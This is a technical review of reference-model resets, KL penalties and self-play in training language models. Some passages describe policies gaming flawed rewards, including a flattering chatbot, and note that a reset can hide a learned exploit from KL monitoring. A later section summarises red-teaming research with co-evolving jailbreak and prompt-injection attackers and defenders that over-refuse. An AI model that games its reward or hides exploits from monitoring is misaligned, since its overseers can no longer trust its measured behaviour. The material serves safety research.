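If flatter optima explain the gains, long stages should help, because the gradient shrinks only after the reward levels off. Ackermann and colleagues found that longer stages generally gave more gold reward for the same KL divergence from the starting model. They settled on 200-step stages because 400-step stages took too much compute. Shorter stages were better in the earlier simulation by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, but it trained on the true reward, so only speed mattered.

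### Mixed results on general instructions

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of varied instructions. A version of GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final responses. For comparison, they tried gradient regularization, which favors flat optima directly by penalizing large gradients. It uses no KL penalty or reference model.

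| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets were no better than a fixed reference overall. Gradient regularization performed best at every size, which supports the idea that flat optima help, but not that resets reliably find them.

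The researchers then repeated the entire process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with newly trained starting models and reward models:

| Training | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. With the two weaker reward models, they did slightly worse than a fixed reference. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with resets helping only when the reward model is accurate enough to guide the policy further from its starting point.

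### Drift when the reference model follows the policy

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem with using a fixed reference in one family of methods for training these models. As the policy improves, it moves far from the reference, which becomes a poor basis for comparison. Many of these methods therefore move the reference toward the policy during training. If the reference moves too quickly, the policy can drift a long way and exploit flaws in the reward. For example, a program that checks whether the text in an image is legible may give a high score to an ugly picture.

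Zhu and colleagues keep the moving reference but add a second KL penalty toward the original model. They strengthen this penalty as the reward rises, because the policy has more opportunity to exploit flaws late in training. The resulting models learned quickly and showed less reward hacking on quality measures outside the training reward.

The effect of an extra fixed reference is easy to calculate for an idealized version with exact stages. Let β be the strength of the penalty toward the moving reference π_k and β_0 the strength of the penalty toward the original model π_0. The best policy at the next stage satisfies

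(β + β_0) · ln π_{k+1}(y) = β · ln π_k(y) + β_0 · ln π_0(y) + r(y) + constant

When the policy stops changing, π_{k+1} equals π_k, the terms containing β cancel, and

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β_0 )

The final policy therefore depends only on the fixed penalty, while the moving penalty affects how training reaches that policy and how quickly. In the earlier flattering-chatbot example, flattery approaches 100% of responses with only a moving reference. Adding a fixed penalty with β_0 = 0.25 stops it at 35.5%, no matter how many stages follow.

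*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses "reference drift" in a different sense, for a policy that moves away from a *fixed* reference because the penalty is too weak. The training reward keeps rising, the KL divergence climbs without limit, and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001.

Verma's advice on resets is inconsistent. In the chapter's summary, Verma recommends a new reference model about every 100 steps, but in the main text, Verma warns that this weakens the tie to the original model and prefers a larger β or an earlier stop. The warning makes more sense when the policy has learned an exploit, because a reset would return the measured divergence to zero and hide the problem while the policy kept the exploit.

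### Using the best checkpoint as the reference

Performance can also collapse when the reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems without a KL penalty. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps, then fell even though the model kept improving on the training problems.

The researchers went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model and resumed training with different penalties:

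- With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the collapse.
- With β at 1, accuracy did not collapse, but it did not improve either.
- With the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

A stronger penalty greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, which training penalizes, but the forward KL divergence fell much less. Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy was abandoning many of the reference model's valid ways to solve problems and relying on a few shortcuts, which reverse KL does little to prevent.

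Their alternative, ARMOR, includes one correct answer from the reference model in each group of responses. The training objective treats the group as coming from a mixture of the reference model and the model being trained. After 200 more steps, the Qwen model reached 43.0% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is the fairer test because the researchers selected checkpoints by their 2024 scores.

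Replacing ARMOR's reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never replacing it. These experiments are therefore evidence against relying on a reverse KL penalty, but not against moving the reference model.

### When the reward model changes too

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences and retrain the reward model several times. Each time, they can continue training the latest policy or restart from the original model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), compares these choices on AlpacaFarm. Overoptimization tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models improved. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies trained without restarting often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

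Elastic Reset, an older method from 2023, pulls the policy back toward its starting point, whereas resetting the reference model removes such a pull. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the policy's parameters. At intervals, it replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the original model.

### What could explain the different results

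Reward quality is one likely reason. Ackermann and colleagues trained their summarization reward models on more than three times as many comparisons as their largest AlpacaFarm set, and summarization was a much narrower task. A policy could therefore move further from its starting point before the reward model became unreliable. In the AlpacaFarm runs, resets also worked best with the most accurate reward model. By contrast, image rewards that measure only one quality give a policy many ways to raise its score without improving the image overall.

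The timing of resets also differed. The summarization stages were long enough for the reward to level off and the optimum to flatten. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, and many stopped earlier. With the usual interval of 200 steps, the shorter runs had time for only two resets. They also stopped when the training win rate was highest. This limits the damage from overoptimization under any method, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of resets.

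It also matters whether training has already damaged the policy before a reset. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested this by starting ARMOR from the best checkpoint and from a collapsed one 60 steps later. ARMOR improved both, but the collapsed model never did as well as the other. NVIDIA's practice of resetting when scores fall is therefore safest if the new reference is a checkpoint from before the fall.

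Finally, the experiments measured different things. Scores on math and programming measure whether a model has become more capable, but not whether it has lost its safety training or picked up bad habits that the reward doesn't measure. Gorbatovski and colleagues did grade harmlessness, and DPO with a moving reference scored better on it, but their training data came from people choosing harmless responses. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reference protected models from training data that encouraged harmful behavior, and resetting the reference would weaken that protection.

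### What developers do now

Developers of recent models have made very different choices:

| Model or method | Reference model during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | A new copy of the policy every 400 steps |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model (2025) | A new copy when progress stalls or scores fall |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 (2025) | None |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | The latest policy, updated at every iteration |
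| GLM-5 and Kimi K3 (2026) | None, but a limit on movement from the version that generated the batch |

Ackermann and colleagues explain that developers often drop the penalty when a program can check the answers, because it slows training and may not improve the result. Liu and colleagues think dropping it suits base models better than models that already reason well, which have useful abilities to preserve. A penalty also helps keep these models' responses varied.

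Some researchers still use a fixed reference when training agents, which take many actions in a row. *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) trains agents that write and run code in long tasks and keeps the base model as the reference throughout. Repeated training on the same tasks tends to narrow what these agents try, and the penalty for moving away from the base model counteracts this.

*RefineFly* (August 2026) trains drones to follow spoken or written directions and changes the reference model once. The first stage uses the initial policy as the reference. The second trains on a different mix of scenes and uses the final policy from the first stage as the reference, so the penalty protects the navigation skills the drone has just learned.

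## Past versions of the model as opponents

In self-play, a policy trains against itself or earlier versions of itself. If the opponent is always the latest version, the policy can win every round and still cycle through the same strategies. Adding older opponents can help, as can a penalty for diverging from a reference model. In most experiments on language models, opponents that are updated during training have produced better policies than fixed ones.

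### Winning every round without progress

In the earlier example of circular preferences, judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Suppose the policy starts by always answering B, and each round of training finds the best reply to the latest policy.

| Round | Opponent | New policy | Win rate against the opponent | Win rate against the starting policy |
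|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | A | C | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | C | B | 80% | 50% |

After three rounds the policy is back where it started, but an engineer who logs only the win rate against the previous version sees 80%, 60% and 80%, which looks like steady improvement. Testing each new policy against all the saved checkpoints would reveal the cycle in round 2, when C loses to B 80% of the time. Such a cycle can't occur under the Bradley-Terry model, because the best reply never changes.

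In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar game with several popular training methods. Iterative DPO, which collects new preferences on the latest policy's responses each round, kept jumping from nearly always giving one response to nearly always giving another. Iterative IPO takes smaller steps, but it also circled the equilibrium instead of settling there.

### Fictitious play, checkpoint pools and leagues

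Fictitious play, a method from 1951, trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all past policies. In the three-response game, if the first policy answers B, the next seven answer A, the following nine answer C and the five after that answer B. These runs keep getting longer, but the mixture approaches the equilibrium, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. After 1,000 policies, the mixture gives them about 43%, 15% and 42% of the time, and the best reply to it wins only 50.4% of the time.

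The latest model still gives a single response that another response beats. Only the mixture of past models is hard to beat, and using it would mean storing every past model and choosing one at random for each prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this is resource-intensive for large language models.

An approximation that takes less compute is to keep a pool of checkpoints. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey. The opponent was the latest checkpoint 60% to 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise, and it stayed fixed during each match. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so training against it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Copying the policy to the opponent after every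 update would change the objective continuously. The final policies won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint tested, so there was no sign of a cycle.

A pool weighted this heavily toward the latest checkpoint would not stop the cycle in the three-response game. If the latest opponent appears 70% of the time and the policy learns the exact best reply each round, it soon goes from A to C to B and back to A. Pools may work better for robots because a robot can see what its opponent is doing and learn a separate counter to each strategy, while the policy in the three-response game has to choose before seeing which response it faces.

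The best-known game-playing systems used different rules for choosing opponents:

| System | Opponent during training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | The best checkpoint so far, until a new one won more than 55% of test games against it | To keep the quality of the training games high |
| AlphaZero (Go, chess and shogi, 2017) | The latest network | To update one network continually, without test matches |
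| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | The latest policy in 80% of games and past versions in 20% | To avoid strategies that work only against the latest version |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II, 2019) | A league of current and past agents | To prevent cycles and expose weaknesses |

In AlphaStar's league, the main agents met an opponent more often if they had trouble beating it. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep defending against old exploits.

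### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium can represent a divided population better than a reward model. Suppose people fall into three groups of nearly equal size, and their combined preferences among three answers are circular. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward always gives one answer, and a small change in the groups' sizes can switch it to another. At equilibrium, the policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and the same change shifts these shares only slightly.

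Their method, Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty to the game. Against an opponent π′, the policy π maximizes

W(π, π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The policy cannot affect the last term, which only keeps the two players' payoffs adding up to a constant. This penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, Nash-MD repeats two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model to form the opponent: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)
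2. Reweight that opponent by each response's win rate against it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η · P(y beats m_t) )

Here η is the step size, and ηβ is the reference model's weight in the geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities. For example, if the policy produces response A 16 times as often as response B, the reference model produces them equally often, and ηβ is 0.25, then the opponent produces A eight times as often as B.

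Ordinary mirror descent would also start its update from m_t, but it would measure win rates against the current policy. Competing against the mixture allows a simple guarantee. If π* is the equilibrium of the penalized game, then

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

Each update shrinks the gap by a fixed fraction, apart from an error that depends on the step size. If the step size decreases at the right rate, the gap after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so developers do not need to store earlier ones.

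However, the penalty changes the equilibrium. In the three-response game, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response a third of the time, the penalized equilibrium gives A 48% of the time, B 21% and C 31%. A policy that always answers A beats it 53% of the time. A smaller β moves the penalized equilibrium closer to the original one, but dividing β by 10 multiplies the bound on the gap by 100.

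Munos and colleagues tested different mixtures on summaries of Reddit posts. They used the starting model as the reference model and PaLM 2, a large language model, to judge the results.

| Reference model's weight in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the self-play model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% |
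| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The policy trained against a fixed opponent did worst even against that opponent, the starting model. This may be because an opponent that loses almost every comparison gives a policy little information about how to improve. A small weight on the reference model seems to help, but the results vary too much between weights of 0.125 and 0.5 to identify the best value. All these runs also used the same training settings, which may have suited some mixtures better than others.

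A method can have a moving opponent without mentioning one. IPO learns from pairs of responses, and if those pairs come from a fixed model, its optimum is the best penalized reply to that model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied a version that samples the pairs from the latest policy instead. They prove that its average update is the same as in self-play, and that its optimum satisfies

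π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats π)/β )

Since π appears on both sides, this is the equilibrium of the penalized game. The loss formula is the same in both versions, but changing the source of the data changes what the policy is optimized for. (SPIN and its variants use the model's past responses differently, as examples of what not to write.)

### Moving the reference model in a preference game

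Two methods from 2024 reach the equilibrium of the original game by moving the reference model. COMAL solves the penalized game, makes its equilibrium the new reference model, and repeats. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea but replaces the reference model and the opponent together after a set number of updates.

In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the KL divergence of the original equilibrium from the policy starts at 0.094. With β fixed, it falls to 0.036 after one stage, 0.015 after two and 0.007 after three. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that this divergence never rises and that the policy converges to an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that each stage is solved exactly and that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce.

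Here, k exact stages are no longer equivalent to one stage at β/k, because the win probabilities change with the opponent. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, every response wins about half the time, so each further stage changes the policy little.

Resets don't protect against a flawed preference model. If one bad response beats all others under that model, the equilibrium of the original game is to give that response every time.

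Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their method on safety, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, and lower scores meant safer responses. On one dataset, the score fell from 6.4 to −3.8 after one round of self-play and to −11.4 after three. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2. The researchers conclude that this policy had overfitted to its opponent. In another test, keeping the reference model fixed throughout also gave clearly worse results.

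The evidence from COMAL is weaker. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for seven passes through a set of instructions and moved the reference model after the second. The model kept improving until the sixth pass, while versions with a fixed reference began to decline after the fifth. But the model's best checkpoint beat the best one with a fixed reference only 51.3% of the time, which could be chance on a test of about 800 instructions. The researchers also cut the step size to a fifth of its previous value when they moved the reference, so either change could explain why the model improved for longer.

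### Keeping self-play compatible with people

In a two-player contest with at most one winner, an equilibrium policy does well against anyone. Games with more players or some need for cooperation can have several equilibria, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use. In 2021, researchers at Meta found evidence of this in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players compete for territory and depend on one another's support. An agent that learned entirely through self-play used a strategy that was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

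A KL penalty toward a model that imitates human players can keep self-play from settling on conventions that humans don't use. Suppose a driver earns a reward of 1 for choosing the same side of the road as everyone else, and the imitation model drives on the right 99% of the time. Even if all the other drivers in self-play switched to the left, the best policy with a penalty weight of β = 0.5 would still drive on the right 93% of the time, so a left-hand convention could not take hold. At β = 0.1, the best policy would follow the others to the left more than 99% of the time.

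In 2022, the Meta researchers used this approach to train two Diplomacy agents, both called Diplodocus. The agents' opponents changed during training, while the human reference stayed fixed. The agents then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in a version of the game without written or spoken negotiation. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

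### Attackers that train alongside the defender

In safety training, a language model can play defender against an attacker that writes prompts to make it misbehave. Developers often train the defender on a fixed collection of attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to play both roles. The attacker disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look harmful, and the defender has to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

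At equilibrium, the defender provably gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes that refusing always earns 0 and that unsafe responses earn less. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average reward, the attacker would always use such prompts. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the policies would not be at equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the model that assigns the rewards. Real training may also never reach the equilibrium. The argument depends, too, on the attacker gaining exactly what the defender loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two sides' goals are not exact opposites. An attacker that also earns rewards for other things, such as variety, might not look for the defender's worst prompt.

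The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of adversarial prompts. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of general instructions.

| Training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, DAN | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
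| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Co-evolving attacker | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Co-evolving attacker, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The co-evolving attacker made the defender much harder to fool on WildJailbreak, but the defender also refused a few more harmless requests. Adding ordinary training examples restored the quality of general answers but reduced the safety gain, and on DAN it eliminated the advantage over fixed attacks. Without those examples, self-play took 44% to 48% longer because it used more training samples, so extra training may explain some of the difference.

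A moving defender can also make the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

OpenAI has used co-evolving attackers on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as web pages and emails. In their smaller experiments, defenders became more robust, and faster, when the attacker trained along with them than when it was frozen. Attackers that trained against a frozen defender learned to beat that defender but did worse against others.

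Wallace and colleagues also tested attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defenders to see whether self-play was making lasting progress. Later attackers did better against almost all of them, which is evidence against a cycle. But attackers facing only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was training too. A varied group of defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses, much as AlphaStar's league did.

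*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) provides further evidence that a moving defender is not enough to keep attacks varied. When the defender trained alongside the attacks, the share of attacks that presented the request as hypothetical rose from 16% to 56% in six rounds. Each defender update was only about 12 optimizer steps, so longer updates might have a different effect.

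An attacker can also become too strong to be useful. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker designs whole tasks for an agent that uses software tools, and gets a higher reward when the agent's average reward is lower. The attacker therefore gets the highest reward for a task that the agent fails on every attempt, but the agent learns nothing from such a task because GRPO needs differences between attempts. *AgentSafeEvo* gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's results vary.

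Defenders may also forget how to resist old attacks as the attacker changes. Methods such as *MAGIC* (2026), which trains the attacker and defender in turn, update the defender only against the current attacker. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) add a replay pool of attacks that once succeeded. The pool favors attacks that still seem dangerous and sometimes retries those whose danger is uncertain. Older test results gradually count for less, because the defender has changed since. The full method, which also rewards the attacker for variety, made defenders more robust to unfamiliar attacks in their experiments.

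Their definition of forgetting would miss some important cases, though. Under this definition, a defender has forgotten if attacks that succeeded at some earlier time succeed more often now than they did then. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time when the attacker discovers it, 10% after the defender has trained on it, and 60% later. The defender has lost most of its resistance, but the definition counts this as a 20-point improvement.

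## Past versions of the model as negative examples

Developers can use responses from an earlier version of a model as examples of what not to write, instead of training the model to beat that version. The contrast with good responses is useful for training while the earlier version is clearly worse, but it fades as the model improves. Two remedies are to score each response separately and to keep some responses from the original model. When models write their own training tasks, filtering out bad tasks can matter more than how the answers are scored.

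### How SPIN works

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs only a set of prompts with good responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on such data, then repeat three steps:

1. The latest checkpoint, π_t, writes a response y′ to each prompt.
2. The policy trains on pairs of y′ and the dataset's own response y, with the loss −ln σ( β · ln( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − β · ln( π(y′)/π_t(y′) ) ).
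3. The trained policy becomes the next checkpoint, π_{t+1}.

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's response always preferred, so it needs no judge. The checkpoint π_t both generates the rejected responses and serves as the reference model.

One example prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response says that it has no current data and that buses are the traditional choice. The starting model made up exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one iteration, the model said it had no recent statistics and described the options in general terms.

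If training minimizes the loss exactly, the next checkpoint is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · ( π_data(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/β)

where π_data gives the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose the dataset gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the checkpoint gives each half the time. At β = 1, one iteration reaches 80% A. At β = 2, it reaches 67%, and later iterations close the rest of the gap. Although SPIN resets its reference model at every iteration, it does not head for a single highest-scoring response, as resets with a fixed reward do. Its implied reward is ln( π_data(y)/π_t(y) ), which is zero once the checkpoint matches the data.

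Training each iteration to its exact minimum can be unstable when β is small. At β = 0.1, the model produces A about a million times as often as B after the first iteration, then produces B almost every time after the next. Each iteration multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/β, so the error grows whenever β is below 0.5. Real training stops well before the exact minimum, which limits these swings. Chen and colleagues suggest raising β as the model approaches the data.

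"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" tests SPIN on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dataset. The paper calls the dataset's responses human, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated them. Over four iterations, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first iteration added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. Training longer on the first checkpoint's responses did not match the second iteration, so replacing the rejected responses with ones from a newer checkpoint helped. SPIN can't improve the model beyond the quality of the dataset's responses, because they remain its fixed target.

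### Why the signal fades

In the example with A and B, the share of each kind of pair changes as the checkpoint approaches the data:

| Dataset's response | Checkpoint's response | Checkpoint gives A 50% of the time | Checkpoint gives A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40% | 16% |
| B | A | 10% | 16% |
| Same response | Same response | 50% | 68% |

At first, pairs that favor A outnumber those that favor B by four to one. Once the checkpoint matches the data, both kinds are equally common and their effects cancel on average. In a finite dataset they won't cancel exactly, so the policy may learn from random differences.

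When both responses are the same, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the policy does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, conclude that every policy becomes optimal at this point, which makes training unstable. That is true of identical pairs, but not of SPIN's average loss. Even when the checkpoint matches the data, many pairs contain different responses, and the average loss over those pairs is lowest if the policy keeps the checkpoint's probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that the data distribution is therefore a stopping point. If the loss were linear instead of logarithmic, every policy would have the same average loss when the checkpoint matches the data.

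As in DPO, the loss also stays the same if both responses become equally rarer, so probability can shift to responses outside the pair.

The pairs themselves also cause problems. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's response is sometimes as good as the dataset's, or better. SPIN still rejects it, and because the implied reward has no limit, training can overfit to these misleading pairs. The paper proposes a penalty on the squared reward, which keeps the ideal reward within fixed bounds. Having a judge choose the better response does not necessarily solve the problem. *S-SPPO* (2026) finds that self-play can degenerate when a preference model confidently picks a winner between two responses with nearly the same meaning.

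*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to study SPIN's instability. The paper notes that SPIN's official code draws rejected responses equally from the two latest checkpoints, although the published algorithm uses only one. In experiments on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this mixture worked better than the latest checkpoint alone. Drawing from all past checkpoints, as in fictitious play, also looked promising.

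They also tried adding a KL penalty toward the original model, which helped on some tasks but changes where training stops. If the penalties toward the original model and the latest checkpoint have equal weight and β = 1, the model in the example would stop at 72% A, between the original model and the data, instead of at 80%.

### Scoring each response separately

SPACE keeps the moving checkpoint but changes the loss. For each response u, let r(u) = ln( π(u)/π_t(u) ). With one generated response for each one in the dataset, the loss is

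−ln σ( r(y) ) − ln σ( −r(y′) )

SPACE uses noise contrastive estimation, which trains the policy as a classifier that labels each response as coming from the dataset or the checkpoint. If the policy starts out identical to the checkpoint and then makes both responses ten times less likely, SPIN's loss stays at 0.693, while SPACE's rises from 1.39 to 2.49. The same is true when the two responses are identical, so in SPACE these pairs keep the policy near the checkpoint.

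Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that SPACE's exact optimum is the data distribution and that training stays there once it arrives. SPIN with β = 1 has the same two properties, so the theorems don't explain why SPACE would work better. SPACE probably has an advantage when data is limited, because SPIN can then lower the probability of the dataset's responses as long as it lowers the probability of the rejected responses more. The researchers observed this in training, where the rewards of both kinds of response fell under SPIN, while the rewards of the dataset's responses rose under SPACE.

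They trained Mistral-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. The untrained model scored 48.4.

| Iteration | SPIN | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 52.4 |

SPIN's average fell by less than a point after its peak, but its scores on individual tasks changed much more. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its score fell from 38.3% to 32.9%, rose to 40.3%, then fell to 34.9%. SPACE rose to 46.0% on the same problems.

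This comparison may exaggerate SPIN's instability. Wang, Chen and colleagues used only the latest checkpoint to generate the rejected responses, whereas Chen and colleagues had also kept the previous iteration's responses in the training set. Alami and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the earlier responses makes a difference.

Generating three responses for each one in the dataset raised SPACE's average after one iteration from 50.2 to 51.3, but the advantage had disappeared by the third iteration. Each iteration also took almost three times as long.

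### Keeping the original model in the comparison

T-SPIN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a response y_0 from the original model to each pair. With its default scale, the loss is

−ln σ( ln π(y) − ln π(y′) ) − w · ln σ( ln π(y′) − ln π(y_0) )

The policy learns to prefer the dataset's response to the checkpoint's, and the checkpoint's to the original model's. The original model writes its responses once, before training, and they never change. The weight w is 0.1, except in the first iteration, when the checkpoint is the original model and w is 0.

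T-SPIN also removes the reference model from the loss and compares the responses' probabilities directly. Like DPO, SPIN scores responses relative to a reference model, so it can favor the dataset's response and still leave it less likely than the rejected one. The researchers found this in almost half of SPIN's training examples.

Its averages on ten benchmarks, starting from a Zephyr model that scored 38.6, were:

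| Iteration | SPIN | T-SPIN without y_0 | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.5 |

By the last iteration, T-SPIN led SPIN by 2.9 points. That lead shrank by about 1.7 points when the researchers left out the original model's responses. Those responses also prevented the dip in the second iteration. T-SPIN slightly outperformed supervised fine-tuning, which scored 42.0 with four times as much data. However, almost nine-tenths of T-SPIN's improvement over the starting model came from two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and a test of instruction following.

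The added comparison keeps the training signal from vanishing, but it does not make the data distribution the optimum. Suppose the checkpoint in the two-response example produces A 80% of the time, matching the data, and the original model produces it 50% of the time. The comparisons between the dataset and the checkpoint are evenly balanced, so without a reference model they favor a 50/50 policy. The comparisons with the original model favor A but have little weight. Minimizing the full loss exactly would therefore lower the probability of A to 54%. Real training starts from the previous checkpoint and stops long before that optimum, which may be why the measured scores kept rising. A version of T-SPIN that kept the reference model did worse in every iteration.

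The results for SPACE and T-SPIN come from different starting models and different sets of benchmarks, so they don't show which method is better. SPACE uses no fixed model, so its results indicate that a fixed model is only one way to steady training.

### Older responses for self-rewarding models

A self-rewarding model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the best and the worst. Unlike in SPIN, the preferred responses can improve along with the model. The rejected ones improve too, which makes the pairs less informative. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four iterations of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

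DPO's update is proportional to

( 1 − σ(r̂) ) · ( ∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l) )

where r̂ is the difference in implied reward between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. If the model represents the two responses in nearly the same way internally, their gradients are nearly equal and the update almost vanishes.

As a remedy, Wang, Wang and colleagues sample seven responses from the original model and seven from the current one. The current model scores all 14. The best response from the current model becomes the preferred one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one. A second stage trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and uses its best response as the preferred one instead if that response scores higher.

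| Method | Iterations | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Rejected responses from the original model | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| The same, plus the future model | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

The older responses alone account for almost all of the gain in the raw win rate, but the length-corrected gain is smaller. The original model's responses tend to be shorter, so the trained model may partly have learned to write longer ones. The full method raised the raw win rate by 17.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by less than one point for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

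### Models that set their own tasks

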